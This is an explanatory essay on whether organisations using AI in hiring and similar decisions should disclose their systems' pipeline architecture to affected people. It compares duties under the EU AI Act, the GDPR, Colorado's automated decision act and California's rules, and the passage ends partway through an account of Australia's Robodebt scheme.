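# Should deployers disclose the architecture of AI systems to the people affected by them?

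## What counts as the architecture of an AI system, and who might be told

Employers, banks, insurers, online platforms and public agencies use AI to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to, which claims to pay and which posts to remove. Such a system often works in several steps. For example, one model reads each document, another scores it, a rule discards those with low scores, and a member of staff looks at the rest. Each part may have been built by a different company. The person affected sees only the result, usually a short message. Should the organisation have to tell that person which steps the system runs and in what order, which models it uses, and where people take part?

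The question has grown as developers have come to assemble products from components that other companies run as online services and continue to control, a change Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. Even a home thermostat may depend on data from a national weather service, which collects readings from thermometers that others own. Each participant may know little about those one or two steps away. Before the current generation of models, *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposed recording the chain of inputs, decisions and effects across connected systems, as a complement to studying the algorithm alone.

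These links are hard to map from outside. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to chart relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Its coverage is densest around the 36 large model providers it started from, and public documents leave out private deals. A person rejected by one employer could therefore learn little from such a map about what lay behind the rejection email.

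### A hiring example

Suppose an employer advertises a job and receives 1,000 applications. It handles them as follows:

1. A parser, which is software that turns a CV into data fields such as job titles, dates and skills, processes all 1,000.
2. A scoring model, which the employer bought from another company, ranks them.
3. A cut-off passes the top 200.
4. A general-purpose language model, of the kind that powers chatbots, writes a summary of each of those 200.
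5. A recruiter reads the summaries and invites 20 people to interview.

That leaves 980 people without an invitation. The cut-off removed 800 of them before anyone read their applications. The other 180 were rejected after a recruiter read a summary, though perhaps not the CV itself. All 980 may receive the same email. If the parser garbled someone's employment history, that applicant cannot tell whether the error or stronger competition led to the rejection.

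The numbers are invented, but the design is realistic. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (Lo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a CV-screening system with four language-model components: an extractor, an evaluator, a summariser and a score formatter. The evaluator can also look up outside material such as university rankings and the company's own hiring criteria. According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), large language models in industrial systems extract job requirements or rewrite poor job descriptions, while smaller ranking models handle most of the traffic. This often balances speed and quality better than running a large model on every application. The same review reports that parsing CVs in many languages and layouts remains difficult even when the output has the correct format, since the fields can still contain the wrong information.

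Faults can also arise from how the parts interact. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that a parser may show no bias when tested alone but still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. They count more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources across the hiring process.

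Two American lawsuits show how little of this an applicant can see. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job seekers allege that software from Workday, which supplies recruitment platforms to employers, discriminated against them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one Workday tool that extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares the two, and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Each employer can switch the tool on or off. Two different companies built the three features in dispute, according to Workday's court filings of 10 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of these features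 and from nearly 500 that had not. It offers this as a reason to doubt that its AI caused the rejections. If the comparison is right, applicants also could not tell from the outcome whether the AI had played any part.

The other case concerns Eightfold, a company that ranks job candidates for large employers. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice allege that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success, and that employers often discard low scorers before anyone looks at their applications. The lawyers say many applicants may not know that Eightfold exists. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), the plaintiffs' main objection is that they had no chance to correct mistakes in Eightfold's reports on them.

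### Deployers, developers, end users and affected persons

A *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system to deal with people, which in the example is the employer. A *developer* builds an AI system or model, so the companies behind the parser, the scoring model and the language model are all developers. The EU's AI Act has close equivalents. Its *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act calls a developer a "provider", a term that also covers a body that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name.

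One organisation can be both developer and deployer, such as an employer that writes the software it uses to score job applicants. A deployer also takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market or substantially modifies one, according to *Actors*, from the Austrian communications regulator RTR.

An *end user* interacts with the system directly, for example by typing to a chatbot. An *affected person* is someone the system helps make a decision about, whether or not they use it. In hiring, these are usually different people. The recruiter reads the ranked list and the summaries, while the rejected applicant filled in a web form and never saw the tool. If the employer adds a chatbot that interviews candidates, the applicant is both, because they then use part of the system that assesses them.

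*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses a medical example to explain why transparency needs a particular audience. A visual explanation of a diagnosis can help the attending doctor without helping the patient. Good documentation for end users may therefore be of no use to affected persons. RTR notes that the AI Act leaves "user" undefined and does not count affected persons among its "actors", which include providers and deployers. Researchers often call affected persons "decision subjects". *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses this term for people subjected to AI decisions by public services.

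### What the architecture includes

Engineers call a system like the employer's a compound AI system. Under the definition adopted in *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), such a system handles a task with multiple interacting components rather than a single model. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) sorts the components into models, algorithms and tools. Models predict, classify or generate. Algorithms follow fixed logic to route inputs, combine results or enforce limits. Tools supply outside capabilities, such as a database or a search index. The designer chooses how to arrange the components and pass data between them ("workflow topology"), and which model to assign to each task, with what settings ("configuration selection"). The employer's cut-off is an algorithm. Its position after the scoring model is part of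 the topology, and the choice of that scoring model over a competitor's is part of the configuration.

The AI Act comes close to this usage. Its *Annex IV* lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. Under "system architecture", the provider must explain how the software components depend on one another, pass results along and fit into the overall processing. The annex covers third-party tools and pre-trained systems under a separate item, and human oversight under another.

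For an applicant, though, it matters a good deal whether a recruiter looks at applications before the cut-off or only afterwards. *Architecture* here therefore has a wider meaning than in the Annex and covers the steps and their order, the component models, and the points where humans take part. A *pipeline* is the sequence of steps that turns input data into a decision, and a *component model* is one of the trained models inside it.

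### Four levels of disclosure

A deployer could tell an applicant four different things about its use of AI.

| Level | What it covers | Specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of use | The fact that the deployer uses AI | "We use AI in our recruitment process." |
| The AI's role in the decision | What the AI contributes, and how much depends on it | "AI scores your application, and the score determines whether a recruiter considers it." |
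| Architecture | The steps and their order, the component models, and the points where humans take part | "Software converts your CV into data fields, a bought scoring model ranks all applications, a language model summarises the top 200, and a recruiter reads the summaries and chooses whom to invite." |
| Decision reasons | The main grounds for one decision about one person | "Your application fell below the cut-off mainly because our system found no forklift licence in your CV." |

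The boundary between the AI's role and its architecture depends on how precisely the deployer writes. "AI assists our recruiters" would be true both of a tool that sorts a list and of a cut-off that removes 800 people. Such descriptions can also be disputed in court. In 2025, Workday argued that its software does not recommend applicants or screen them out. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that this contradicted the plaintiffs' well-pleaded allegations and Workday's own description of the tool, and held that taking part in a decision is broader than rejecting someone automatically. The ruling settled only whether other applicants should receive notice of the case.

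The reasons for a decision are different information from the architecture. The architecture is the same for all 1,000 applicants, and the employer can publish it before anyone applies. The reasons exist only once the system has processed a particular application. An applicant who receives only the forklift sentence learns what the system failed to find, but not that it used a parser to read the CV. If they received only the architecture, they would know about the parser but not what it extracted.

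All four levels fall well short of publishing source code (the program text that developers write) or model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). A competitor could run or copy a component with its code and weights, but not with a paragraph about the order of the steps. The scoring model's code also wouldn't reveal that this employer passes 200 applications, or that its recruiter reads summaries instead of CVs, because those choices lie outside the model.

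Architecture disclosures can vary in detail. An employer might write only "a bought scoring model", name the supplier, or give the exact version and link to its model card. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended use, data, test results and limits.

### Who might be told

The people affected by an AI system are one of several possible audiences for disclosure. Sharma and Molamohammadi compare what each party in hiring controls with what it cannot see. In their analysis, applicants can complain, contest a decision or opt out, with unknown consequences, but they cannot see the scoring methods or filtering criteria.

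Deployers are also among those who might be told. Employers that deploy AI systems choose the supplier and the settings, but they often receive only high-level summaries and cannot inspect the algorithms they bought. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes such gaps mostly to commercial confidentiality, which keeps knowledge of risks from passing down the supply chain. It adds that some risks arise only when the parts interact, so a supplier may not know it has created one.

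Regulators have the power to investigate and penalise, but they struggle with technical complexity and with gaps between jurisdictions. Independent auditors, whom a deployer, developer or authority may engage, often have limited access to proprietary systems and training data. Both groups could make use of far more detail than an applicant would want.

The wider public includes journalists, researchers, trade unions and people deciding whether to apply. They can look for patterns across thousands of decisions that no single applicant could detect. Drawing on research into content moderation, Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that an explanation may be enough for a single case, but that examining large-scale bias requires data on many decisions and study of the human and automated processes behind them.

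### From disclosure to a successful challenge

The practical case for telling affected persons about the architecture depends on a chain of six links:

1. The information exists. Someone must know the whole pipeline, including the parts that the employer bought.
2. It reaches the person, at a time when it is still useful.
3. The person understands it well enough to see where their own application might have gone wrong.
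4. It changes their trust in the system. The aim is *calibrated trust*, which is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not.
5. It prompts a challenge, by correction, appeal, complaint or lawsuit. *Contesting* covers all of these.
6. The challenge succeeds, because someone has the authority and the evidence to change the outcome.

Murray-Rust and colleagues use a distinction from the study of government between nominal and effective transparency. Transparency is nominal when an organisation releases information that its audience cannot understand or use, and effective when the audience can do both. They also want transparency to be linked to a possibility of action, and quote an earlier writer's warning that it "has limited consequences when the choice is nil".

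Losses along the chain multiply. Suppose the parser misread 64 of the 800 CVs below the cut-off, all 64 applicants deserved a second look, and the employer has a full description of its pipeline. If half of those who reach each of the remaining five links get past it, 2 people get a correction (64 × (1/2)⁵). If nine in ten get past each link, about 38 do. The rates are invented, but the calculation shows why a well-written notice can achieve little when a later link is weak.

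The fourth link can also weaken the fifth, because an applicant who reads that a recruiter makes the final choice may trust the process more and not challenge a parsing error.

Some benefits of disclosure don't depend on the applicant challenging the decision. A regulator could find the parser's fault during an inspection, or a journalist could find it by comparing many cases. While writing its description, the employer might notice that nobody looks at the 800.

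## What the law already makes deployers tell affected people

The employer in the hiring example would owe its rejected applicants some information under each of four regimes: the EU's AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Colorado's new act on automated decisions, and California's privacy regulations. None requires the employer to describe the whole pipeline to an applicant, though Colorado's act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest. The 800 people rejected at the cut-off usually have stronger rights than the 180 rejected after a recruiter read their summaries.

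### The EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that generally make a system high-risk. They include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the employer's scoring model almost certainly qualifies. Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is being used. A line in the job advertisement such as "We use AI to assess applications" would probably be enough, even though it gives applicants no information about the cut-off.

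After a decision, the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives affected people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant who suspects discrimination could readily say that it does.

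One of the 800 might receive this reply:

> A scoring model ranked all 1,000 applications. We rejected those below 200th place without reading them. The model placed you 431st, mainly because it found no forklift licence in your CV.

The first two sentences explain the AI's role, and the third gives the main elements of the decision. An applicant who does hold a licence would know what to dispute. But Article 86 doesn't specify how detailed an explanation must be, beyond "clear and meaningful", so a reluctant employer might try saying only "AI helped us to compare candidates". The article also doesn't require the employer to name the model or its supplier, or to mention other software that handled the CV.

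Article 50 adds nothing in this case. It requires that people who interact directly with an AI system be told they are dealing with a machine, which would help an applicant interviewed by a chatbot but not one who filled in a web form.

The Act requires a proper description of the architecture in the technical documentation that Annex IV prescribes. The provider of the scoring model writes this documentation and keeps it available for the authorities. The applicant has no right to see it, and the employer receives a different document, the instructions for use. An authority that obtained the technical documentation would learn about the scoring model, and perhaps how its provider expects people to supervise it, but not about the employer's own choices, such as the cut-off. It would have to ask the employer how the full pipeline is assembled.

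Much of this does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the Article 26(11) notice, the Annex IV documentation and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Article 50 duty to identify chatbots kept its original date and already applies. The delay does not cover Article 86, but the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, so applicants can probably make little use of it before December 2027.

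### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In the meantime, applicants in the EU can rely on the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation processes about them. If the organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same kind of information without being asked, around the time it obtains the data. In hiring, this information usually appears in a privacy notice on the application page.

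The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a solely automated decision. The 800 fit that description well. The 180 are a less certain case because the answer depends on how much the recruiter's part counts. The EU Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment also bears on that question.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much clearer what "meaningful information" requires. A woman identified as CK wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court and argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more than it already had.

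In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court held that this did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score.

The victory did not get CK an explanation. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new. CK challenged the council's decision, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what D&B should disclose. The expert's list comprised:

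- the personal data that D&B had processed;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation against them. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received, including a score, showed her as a very good credit risk, yet the phone operator had turned her down as a bad one.

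The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025 that a person can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in reaching the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data was used in the decision, however complex the processing is. For profiling like D&B's, the Court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the outcome.

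This supports architecture disclosure up to a point. A "procedure" most naturally includes the main steps that led to the result, and the words "actually applied" rule out a generic account of how such software works. On the other hand, an employer that published a complete technical description of its pipeline and nothing simpler would fail the test. The judgment also says nothing about naming suppliers or models. For one of the 800, an adequate explanation might run:

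> Software extracted your job titles, dates and licences from your CV. A model scored these against the job advertisement, and our system rejected everyone below 200th place. With a forklift licence, you would have been among the top 200.

A person can understand an explanation like this but cannot check it. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this partly through the right to a copy of one's data, which covers data the organisation generates itself, such as a credit profile. If D&B had never given CK the profile the operator relied on, she could use this right to get it, and D&B would then have to explain why it differed from the score it had sent her.

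The copy may be more useful than the explanation to the applicant whose employment history the parser garbled. It should include the fields the parser extracted, and comparing them with the CV would reveal the mistake. The right to a copy does not depend on full automation, so the 180 have it as well.

The judgment also requires an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court must weigh the competing interests case by case, and the result should not be a refusal to provide any information at all. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret, and the Court found that exclusion incompatible with the GDPR.

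CK's case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The Court answered more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and the case then returned to Vienna. Few rejected applicants would pursue an explanation for that long.

### Colorado after a rejection

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. It replaced an earlier state AI law that had never taken effect. Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) is technology that processes personal data to produce an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The main duties apply where that output "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan, housing, insurance or public benefits. The act covers non-profits and has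 no exemption for small organisations (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

The state's Attorney General had to write detailed rules before the act took effect. The office published a first draft on 11 August 2026 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*) and an interim draft on 6 October. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, by the recruitment newsletter writer Staney (2026), reports that the Attorney General adopted the final rules on 19 November. The details below come from the drafts unless stated otherwise, and the adopted rules may differ in places.

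A deployer must give notice before using covered automated decision-making technology. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a prominent public notice can satisfy this duty. After an "adverse outcome", such as rejection for a job, the deployer must disclose more. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill describes this second disclosure as a plain-language account of the technology's role, due within 30 days of the decision.

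The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, specifies what that account must contain. The deployer must describe the specific purpose for which it used the ADMT, the role the ADMT played in the decision, and "the role of any human reviewer(s) and other ADMT or similar systems". The last requirement covers a good deal of the architecture. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated system produced a score, which carried the same weight as scores from the employees who interviewed the candidate. In another, a landlord explains that an automated system scores applicants to set security deposits and that an employee reviews the score together with the inputs.

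The same disclosure covers the reasons. The deployer must give the principal ones, identify any inferences it drew and the data behind them, and reveal a score if the score was part of the reason. It must also disclose any factor that led to automatic denial. One of the 800 might therefore read:

> We have rejected your application. An automated system scored every application, and we did not consider those ranked below 200th. No employee reviewed yours. The system gave you a score of 41 out of 100, based on the job titles, dates and licences in your CV. Your score was low mainly because the system found no forklift licence.

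This applicant would know the order of the steps that mattered most, where the cut-off fell and that nobody had looked at the application. A deployer that cannot explain how the ADMT influenced the decision, or give the principal reasons accurately, does not comply. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips concludes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that employers will not be able to use a vendor's tool for such decisions in Colorado if the vendor cannot supply the main reasons behind an individual output.

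The required reasons can still lack detail. The August draft accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the researcher Kerry Thornhill filed on the October draft, shows that an applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. An applicant who learns that the system recorded four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve can question the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

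#### The tool and the data

The disclosure must also explain how to learn more about the technology. In the August draft, a link leads to a page listing the ADMT's name, version number and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The page must be available immediately and at any hour, and the deployer may not ask visitors to prove who they are. A journalist or trade union with the link could presumably read it as easily as the applicant. Deployers must identify each data source by name, whether it is a data broker, a court, a school or a social media company. If a broker obtained the data from someone else, the deployer must name the original source too.

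In the hiring example, the page would identify the scoring model but not necessarily any models it is built on. The draft covers those in a separate rule for "midstream developers", companies that build someone else's covered ADMT into their own product. They must make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documentation and then pass it on to their customers. The draft's example is a company that builds an application on other firms' large language models and sells it to customers who use it in consequential decisions. Those customers have no duty to forward the documents to the people affected. The rule still helps applicants indirectly, because an employer has to know about a component to explain it.

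A person can also request the personal data used in the decision. Under the August draft, this data includes every ADMT input about the person and the final score, rank or recommendation. As under the GDPR, an applicant would be most likely to catch the parser's mistake by checking this data. They could then have the data corrected and the decision rerun.

Applicants can also ask for human review, to the extent "commercially reasonable". The August draft calls for a reviewer who did not make the original decision, where feasible, and prohibits using ADMT in the review. The deployer has 45 days to report the result, the type of review, the factors considered and the reasons.

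The review can be narrow. In one example, a shop uses ADMT to reject a customer's application for its credit card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, but need not look at the underlying evidence. A review should be more useful to an applicant whose CV was misread, because the draft lists transcription errors among the faults that may call for correcting the system and repeating the process.

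#### Ways to say less

The August draft does not require a deployer to reveal a trade secret, but the deployer must tell the person that it is withholding something. A developer that withholds information from a deployer must cite its legal authority and still provide enough to meet its duties in a form that protects the secret. Under the GDPR, D&B would have had to show its alleged secret to an authority or court, whereas a Colorado deployer initially decides for itself whether to withhold the information and sends a notice. The Attorney General can enforce the act as consumer protection law, but the applicant would first have to suspect that the trade secret claim was unfounded.

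Another exception could remove the most useful part of the disclosure, the account of what the AI and the human reviewers did. Federal law already requires notices when an employer rejects someone based on a "consumer report", such as a background check from an outside agency. In the August draft's example, an employer uses ADMT containing such information to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and sends the federal notice to the other 77. The employer must add the link to information about the tool and an explanation of Colorado's rights, but need not send the separate account. The exception could apply to Eightfold's customers if the plaintiffs establish that its candidate scores are consumer reports.

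### From the August draft to the adopted rules

The October draft renumbered the rules and changed several of them. Crenshaw (2026), a critic writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, gives a detailed account in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

| Subject | August draft | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Two possible standards, offered for comment | One standard, with a presumption that the deployer can rebut (Rule 6.1) |
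| Data sources | Each source by name, including the original source behind a broker (Rule 6.6) | Still by name, with a presumption that the deployer knows its vendors' sources (Rule 7.6) |
| Scores and ranks | Included in the data a person can request (Rule 7.3) | Still included, but the right to correction does not extend to them (Rules 8.3 and 8.4) |
| Relevant data that the deployer does not hold | No duty to list who holds it | A list of every third party that holds it, with instructions, within 15 days (Rules 8.3 and 8.4) |

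The row on material influence most affects who receives a disclosure. In August, Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* reported that the Department was seeking views on two standards for deciding when an output is more than a minimal factor. According to Crenshaw, the October draft presumed material influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. A deployer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that someone had independently reviewed substantial information.

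The adopted wording may be broader. Staney quotes Rule 6.2 as presuming influence where a tool produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during decision-making. Staney mentions no requirement that the output match the outcome. If there is none, a recruiter who reviews the score and rejects a highly ranked candidate would also trigger the presumption, and the employer would need evidence that the score made no difference.

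Business groups objected that parts of the October draft were unworkable, while the privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer groups complained that deployers could use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. The effect of the adopted rules won't be clear until deployers start sending notices in 2027.

### California before the decision

California's regulations on ADMT also take effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike Colorado's act, they put much of their detail in a notice that people receive before the decision. Zweifel-Keegan describes a "pre-use notice", which a business must give prominently when it collects the personal information it plans to process, or earlier. The notice covers:

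- which kinds of personal information influence the result;
- what sort of output the system produces, and what the business does with it;
- whether the output is the only factor in the decision;
- what part a human plays;
- how the business would decide if the person opted out.

A notice for the hiring example could say that software scores each application on the job titles, dates and licences in the CV, that the score alone determines which 200 applications go forward, and that a recruiter chooses from those. Applicants who read this before applying, when it is not too late to act on it as it would be in a rejection notice, could make their licence easy to find or apply elsewhere.

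Afterwards, people can request access to information about their own case. The business must explain the system's purpose and how the system processed their information to produce the output. It must also provide the output, and say how it used the output and what the outcome was. Together, the notice and the access right cover more of the procedure than Article 86 does, but they do not appear to include the tool's version number or developer, which Colorado requires.

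The regulations cover fewer deployers and fewer systems. They bind only businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households. A system counts as automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, which the regulations determine with a three-part test of human involvement. The cut-off that removes 800 people clearly meets the definition, because nobody looks at those applications. If the recruiter's involvement in choosing among the remaining 200 satisfies the test, that choice falls outside the regulations.

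The right to opt out also has an exception that could cover hiring tools. A business need not offer an alternative process if it uses the ADMT solely to assess candidates' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An applicant might therefore learn how the system works but be unable to opt out.

California's regulations also differ from Colorado's act in leaving out insurance and public benefits. Neither state's list of covered decisions includes the removal of social media posts, for which the EU separately requires reasons under its Digital Services Act.

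### Steps that nobody has to mention

An applicant can be rejected because the parser or the language model that writes the summaries made a mistake. Yet the AI Act and Colorado's act each contain an exemption that may let deployers leave such software out of the disclosure.

In the EU, Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system covered by Annex III from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm. This can apply to a system that performs a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task for an assessment. The Act's preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, which fairly describes parsing a CV. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their performance at work. Copying dates from a CV into a table probably isn't profiling, but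 estimating "seniority" from those dates might be.

If the employer bought the parser separately and the exemption applies, the applicant has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of it. The employer could truthfully explain that the scoring model found only four months of experience, without mentioning that the parser had misread the dates. If one company had sold the parser and the scoring model as a single recruitment system, the applicant would have a better case for an explanation of both.

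Colorado's exemption, by contrast, depends on what the tool is used for. Fisher Phillips reports that the definition of ADMT excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The language model in the example only summarises, so the act would not cover it even if it left the forklift licence out of a summary and the recruiter rejected the candidate for lacking one. The employer would lose the exemption if it also asked the model to recommend whom to interview.

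The parser has a weaker claim to this exemption than the language model, because it organises information for the scoring model and no human reviews the fields before the cut-off. Under the August draft, a deployer might have to mention it as one of the "other ADMT or similar systems". If another tool had already triggered the disclosure, the deployer could even have to describe an exempt summariser as one of the "similar systems".

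Because of that proviso, the 180 might be told very little. The scoring model had put them in the top 200, so its output did not match their rejection, and the October draft's presumption of material influence would not have applied. Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption could apply if the recruiter saw their scores. If the recruiter saw only the summaries, the employer could argue that no covered ADMT had influenced the rejection. The applicants might then receive only the general notice of use, even though nobody had read anything about them except an AI-written paragraph.

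Article 86 leaves these applicants in a similar position, because it applies only to decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The scoring model is high-risk, but it helped them. The summariser may have hurt them, but its provider might claim the exemption for preparatory tasks. That claim might not succeed, because a summary that highlights strengths and weaknesses comes close to evaluating a person.

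The GDPR has no equivalent exemption for individual components. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the "procedure", meaning the use of someone's data to obtain a result, however many programs take part. For the 800, the explanation should cover the parser if it affected their ranking, though the employer has some room to leave it out because the explanation must be concise. The 180 face the earlier difficulty that a recruiter made the final decision. They can still request a copy of their data, which should include the summary, but the rejection email need not mention the summary, so they would have to know to ask.

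### What each regime requires, for whom and when

| Regime | Item disclosed | Audience | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | That the deployer uses a high-risk system in decisions about the person | Affected person | When the deployer uses the system, from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | That the person is dealing with an AI system | End user | By the first interaction, since 2 August 2026 |
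| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Affected person | After the decision, on request; probably of little use before 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Annex IV | The provider's technical documentation, including the system architecture | Authorities | Ready before the system goes on the market, from 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The existence of solely automated decisions and the logic involved | Affected person | Around the time the organisation obtains the data |
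| GDPR, Article 15 | A copy of the person's data; for solely automated decisions, the procedure and principles actually applied | Affected person | On request |
| Colorado, notice of use | That the deployer uses covered ADMT | Affected person; a public notice can suffice | Before use |
| Colorado, adverse outcome disclosure | The role of the ADMT, human reviewers and other systems, with the principal reasons | Affected person | Within 30 days of the decision |
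| Colorado, information about the tool | Its name, version and developer, and the data sources by name | Affected person; the August draft allows no identity check | On request, immediately if online |
| Colorado, access to data | The inputs about the person and the resulting score or rank | Affected person | On request, within 45 days in the August draft |
| Colorado, developers' documents | Intended uses, limitations, training data categories and instructions | Deployers and downstream developers | When the developer supplies the technology |
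| California, pre-use notice | The data that affect the output, how the business uses the output, and the human's part | Affected person | At or before collection of the data |
| California, right of access | How the system processed the person's data, the output and its use in the decision | Affected person | After the decision, on request |

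## Disclosing the order of the steps

An applicant who knows the main reason for a rejection still doesn't know how the employer reached that decision. A description of the pipeline could show which step removed the applicant, what data that step used, and which later checks were never applied to them.

Suppose the employer's parser drops part of the work history from 3% of CVs, and every affected CV scores below the cut-off as a result. The employer rejects 30 of its 1,000 applicants on false data and tells each of them that they had "insufficient experience". That reason accurately describes the scoring step, because the model received very little experience to score. An applicant with nine years in the trade might suspect a mistake, or might assume that the other candidates had more experience.

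If the real qualifications of the 30 were typical, about 6 of them (20%) belonged in the top 200, and the rest would have missed the cut-off anyway. The recruiter interviews one in ten of the top 200, so together these applicants lose an average of 0.6 interviews per vacancy because of the fault. Nobody would notice that in a single round of hiring, but an employer that filled 100 such vacancies would give about 60 interviews to the wrong people.

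Now suppose the rejection email also includes a description of the steps:

> Software copies your work history from your CV into a form. A scoring model ranks all applications using only that form. We reject everyone below 200th place. A recruiter then reads summaries of the remaining applications.

The applicant can work out that a mistake in the form would lower their rank, and that no member of staff would have seen the mistake, because the recruiter gets involved only after the cut-off. They still can't tell whether a mistake lowered their own rank. Any one of the 800 has roughly a 1 in 27 chance of being among the 30. But they now know the form exists and have a reason to use their right to a copy of it.

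### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm on a far larger scale by putting simple steps in a bad order. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid social security benefits, used automation to find and recover supposed overpayments. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) contrast the scheme's comparatively simple algorithm with machine-learning systems and conclude that its harms were predictable from the start.

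A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, which appears in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the process in roughly this order:

1. DHS obtained from the tax office the income that employers had reported for each benefit recipient over a period, often a whole financial year.
2. An automated system compared this with the income the recipient had declared to DHS.
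3. If the two differed, DHS wrote to the recipient and told them to explain the difference online.
4. If the recipient did not reply, did not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
5. If the averaged income for a fortnight was above the amount a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the system raised a debt, in many cases with a 10% penalty.
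6. DHS recovered the money from current benefits, through repayment arrangements or from tax refunds, and used debt collectors if people did not respond.

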